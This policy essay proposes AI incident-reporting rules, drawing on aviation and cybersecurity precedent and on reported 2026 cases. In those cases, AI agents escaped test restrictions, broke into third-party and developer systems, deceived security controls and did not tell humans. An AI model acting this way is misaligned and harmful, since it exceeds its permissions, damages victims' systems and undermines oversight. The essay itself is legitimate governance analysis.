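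Whoever receives the reports is likely to get too many to investigate each one. At the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, a million training episodes would produce about 500 attempts to get round network restrictions and 100 successes, from one model at one company. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a related worry about "reporting fatigue" when one event triggers duties under several EU laws. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems is meant to limit that overlap.

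Grouping related episodes would solve much of this problem. A hundred episodes in which a model used the same faulty setting could be reported as one finding with a count. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on unreleased models for similar reasons. But with quarterly reports, OpenAI's June warning would have arrived after the July breach, so the most serious near misses need to be reported faster.

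A second drawback is that near-miss reports describe weaknesses, sometimes before anyone has fixed them. A collection of such reports from every large developer would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. This is a reason to keep technical detail out of the first report and let officials inspect it at the company. It is a weaker reason to withhold the fact that an incident happened, because an attacker would learn very little from a statement such as "An agent obtained administrator rights on an internal server."

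The effect on companies' incentives is harder to deal with. A duty to report that starts when a developer discovers an incident already favours developers that monitor poorly. Requiring them to report near misses too would make this worse, because there are many more of them to find. Arnold and Llerena warn about a version of this problem. If a duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. They would set minimum requirements and let companies combine or anonymise some reports.

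Voluntary disclosure has the same problem to a greater degree, because only the companies that disclose incidents attract scrutiny. A compulsory rule at least applies to every company. But a rule that requires companies to report near misses without requiring them to monitor for them could leave regulators knowing less than before, because companies may avoid looking for incidents they would have to report. Protecting companies from penalties for a near miss would also help, as long as they could still be penalized for later failing to fix its cause.

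### What aviation and cybersecurity rules can teach

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976, and its history of the system traces it to the TWA crash.

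Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send voluntary reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. NASA is a good recipient because it has no power to punish anyone. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

AI developers share risks in a similar way. Tests in Irregular's environment affected four of them, and a warning from one could have protected the other three, but nobody noticed the breaches until July. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, whereas the evidence of an AI near miss may be a few lines in one of 481 million transcripts. None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack reported it to a human.

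Protection for people who report would also work differently in AI. Aviation's system protects an individual who made a mistake, often from a regulator that could suspend their licence. In AI, the company holds the records and faces most of the consequences, and an engineer who reports over its objections needs protection from their employer. Aviation also has compulsory accident reports and a separate investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, with legal power to obtain evidence. Voluntary near-miss reports supplement these, so an AI scheme that copied only the voluntary reports would lack the compulsory elements.

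Cybersecurity rules are closer in subject. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, requires an organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers important sectors such as energy and health, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. It applies to incidents that have caused or could cause serious disruption, and it makes near-miss reports voluntary. These rules show that companies can report quickly with incomplete facts, so the argument that 72 hours is unworkable for AI developers is weak.

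AI incidents differ from ordinary cyber intrusions in who can be required to report. Cybersecurity rules place the duty on the organisation that suffered the breach, because ordinary attackers will not report themselves. In 2026 most victims did not notice the intrusions, while the developers had detailed records of what their models did. An AI rule can require the developer operating the model to report, whereas earlier cybersecurity rules could not realistically require this of an attacker.

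### Independent investigation of causes

Even a prompt and complete report may not explain why a model behaved as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that blocks deletions unless a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would look for a way past the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures. Because the action is the same in both cases, the company cannot tell from a description of it which remedy to use.

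METR proposed independent investigations of such incidents on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with outside researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine the behaviour itself, including which safeguards were active, how the model's reasoning changed, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also examine causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would address those causes.

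Answering these questions would require the wide access to models, transcripts, staff and training data that METR has asked for. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests starting with shorter ones to establish the basic facts.

The investigation at OpenAI in August fell well short of this. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators agreed in advance to answer seven questions and could not run the main model to test what had caused its behaviour.

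Companies have reasonable objections to wider access. Training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets, and METR also works with their competitors. Transcripts of a real attack contain working methods and possibly live passwords belonging to the victim. Running the model again means reactivating the system that caused the breach, which OpenAI had locked away. Outside investigators are also targets. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

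Most of these objections concern how investigators get access, not whether they should have it. Investigators can work on the company's premises and equipment, as they did in August, and run the model in a sealed environment with the victim's passwords removed. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee did the testing and found several new weaknesses. So outsiders can do sensitive work inside a developer and find problems its own staff have missed.

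Trade secrets justify redactions, but the company should not have the final say on what to redact. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets METR dispute a redaction publicly, which helps, but readers still cannot see what is missing. A regulator or court could read the full text and decide whether the redactions are justified. That process would be slower and more adversarial, and staff who spoke freely to METR might bring lawyers to an official interview.

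Independent investigation also depends on preserving evidence. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems, because models may try to cover up what they do. A reporting law could require a developer to keep the relevant transcripts, model versions and training records from the moment it suspects a breach. This would keep a full investigation possible and would cost little by comparison.

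### A sample trigger

A rule aimed at the 2026 breaches could read as follows:

> A developer must report when a model that it operates, or that a contractor operates for it, gains access to a third party's computer system, account or non-public data without permission. The duty applies regardless of whether the developer has released the model, whether the access occurs during a test, or how much harm it causes. Once the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect such access, it must tell the third party immediately and the regulator within 72 hours. It may correct either notice later.

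This is narrower than the federal AI Incident Reporting Act, which would also cover evasion, deception and dangerous abilities. The table shows how it would apply to the known cases and to an ordinary failed test.

| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Agents entered production systems |
| Medicare portal | Yes | The model ran commands on the server |
| Anthropic's four incidents, and Meta's | Yes | Each model entered a real organisation's systems |
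| Google's three break-ins | Yes | The models got in, even if they took nothing |
| Victorian health reporting system | Probably | Agents used an exposed key without permission |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | No | The attempts failed |
| German wiki | Disputed | Anyone could edit the site |
| Results posted on GitHub | No | The model entered nothing closed to it |
| Visa forms sent to the State Department | No | The form was open to the public |
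| OpenAI's internal network, June | No | The network belonged to the developer |
| A test agent crashes its practice server and never finds the flag | No | The server was part of the test |

The rule would have covered every confirmed breach by a developer's model without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI would have had to tell both Services Australia and a regulator about the Medicare portal in August instead of September. Google would have had to report within days of hearing from Irregular in late July, instead of deciding for itself that no disclosure was necessary. Even a badly failed test would not have to be reported if the agent stayed on machines set aside for it.

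Some cases would still cause arguments. Infobae reports that some agents on the German wiki tried to exploit flaws in the site, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* says they deceived its security systems. OpenAI denies that this was hacking. If agents did get past a security control, the rule would apply. "Without permission" is also unclear for websites that expose more than their owners intended, such as the New South Wales mapping tool that returned internal job logs. A regulator would need to say whether following an open link counts as access without permission. Otherwise, companies would report either every badly configured website or none.

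The rule would also not cover the UK AI Security Institute's tests, because the institute is neither a developer nor a developer's contractor. Extending the duty to anyone who runs a frontier model with reduced safeguards would fix this. Even then, the rule would not cover the institute's agents' attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, because the maintainer refused the change. Requiring reports of every attempt would cover it, but would again produce too many reports.

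The worst omission from a rule limited to third parties is the June intrusion into OpenAI's internal network, which was the most useful warning of the summer. A second trigger could cover a model that gains administrator rights on any system outside its test, including the developer's own. With the same 72-hour limit, a report on the June intrusion would have been due on 30 June, a week before OpenAI restarted the test. Developers could report less serious escapes, such as a model reaching the internet and doing nothing there, in a quarterly count grouped by cause.

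Neither trigger would have made Anthropic notice its January breach before August. To do that, the law would also have to require developers to monitor supposedly offline tests for outgoing traffic and to keep the records long enough for someone to check them.
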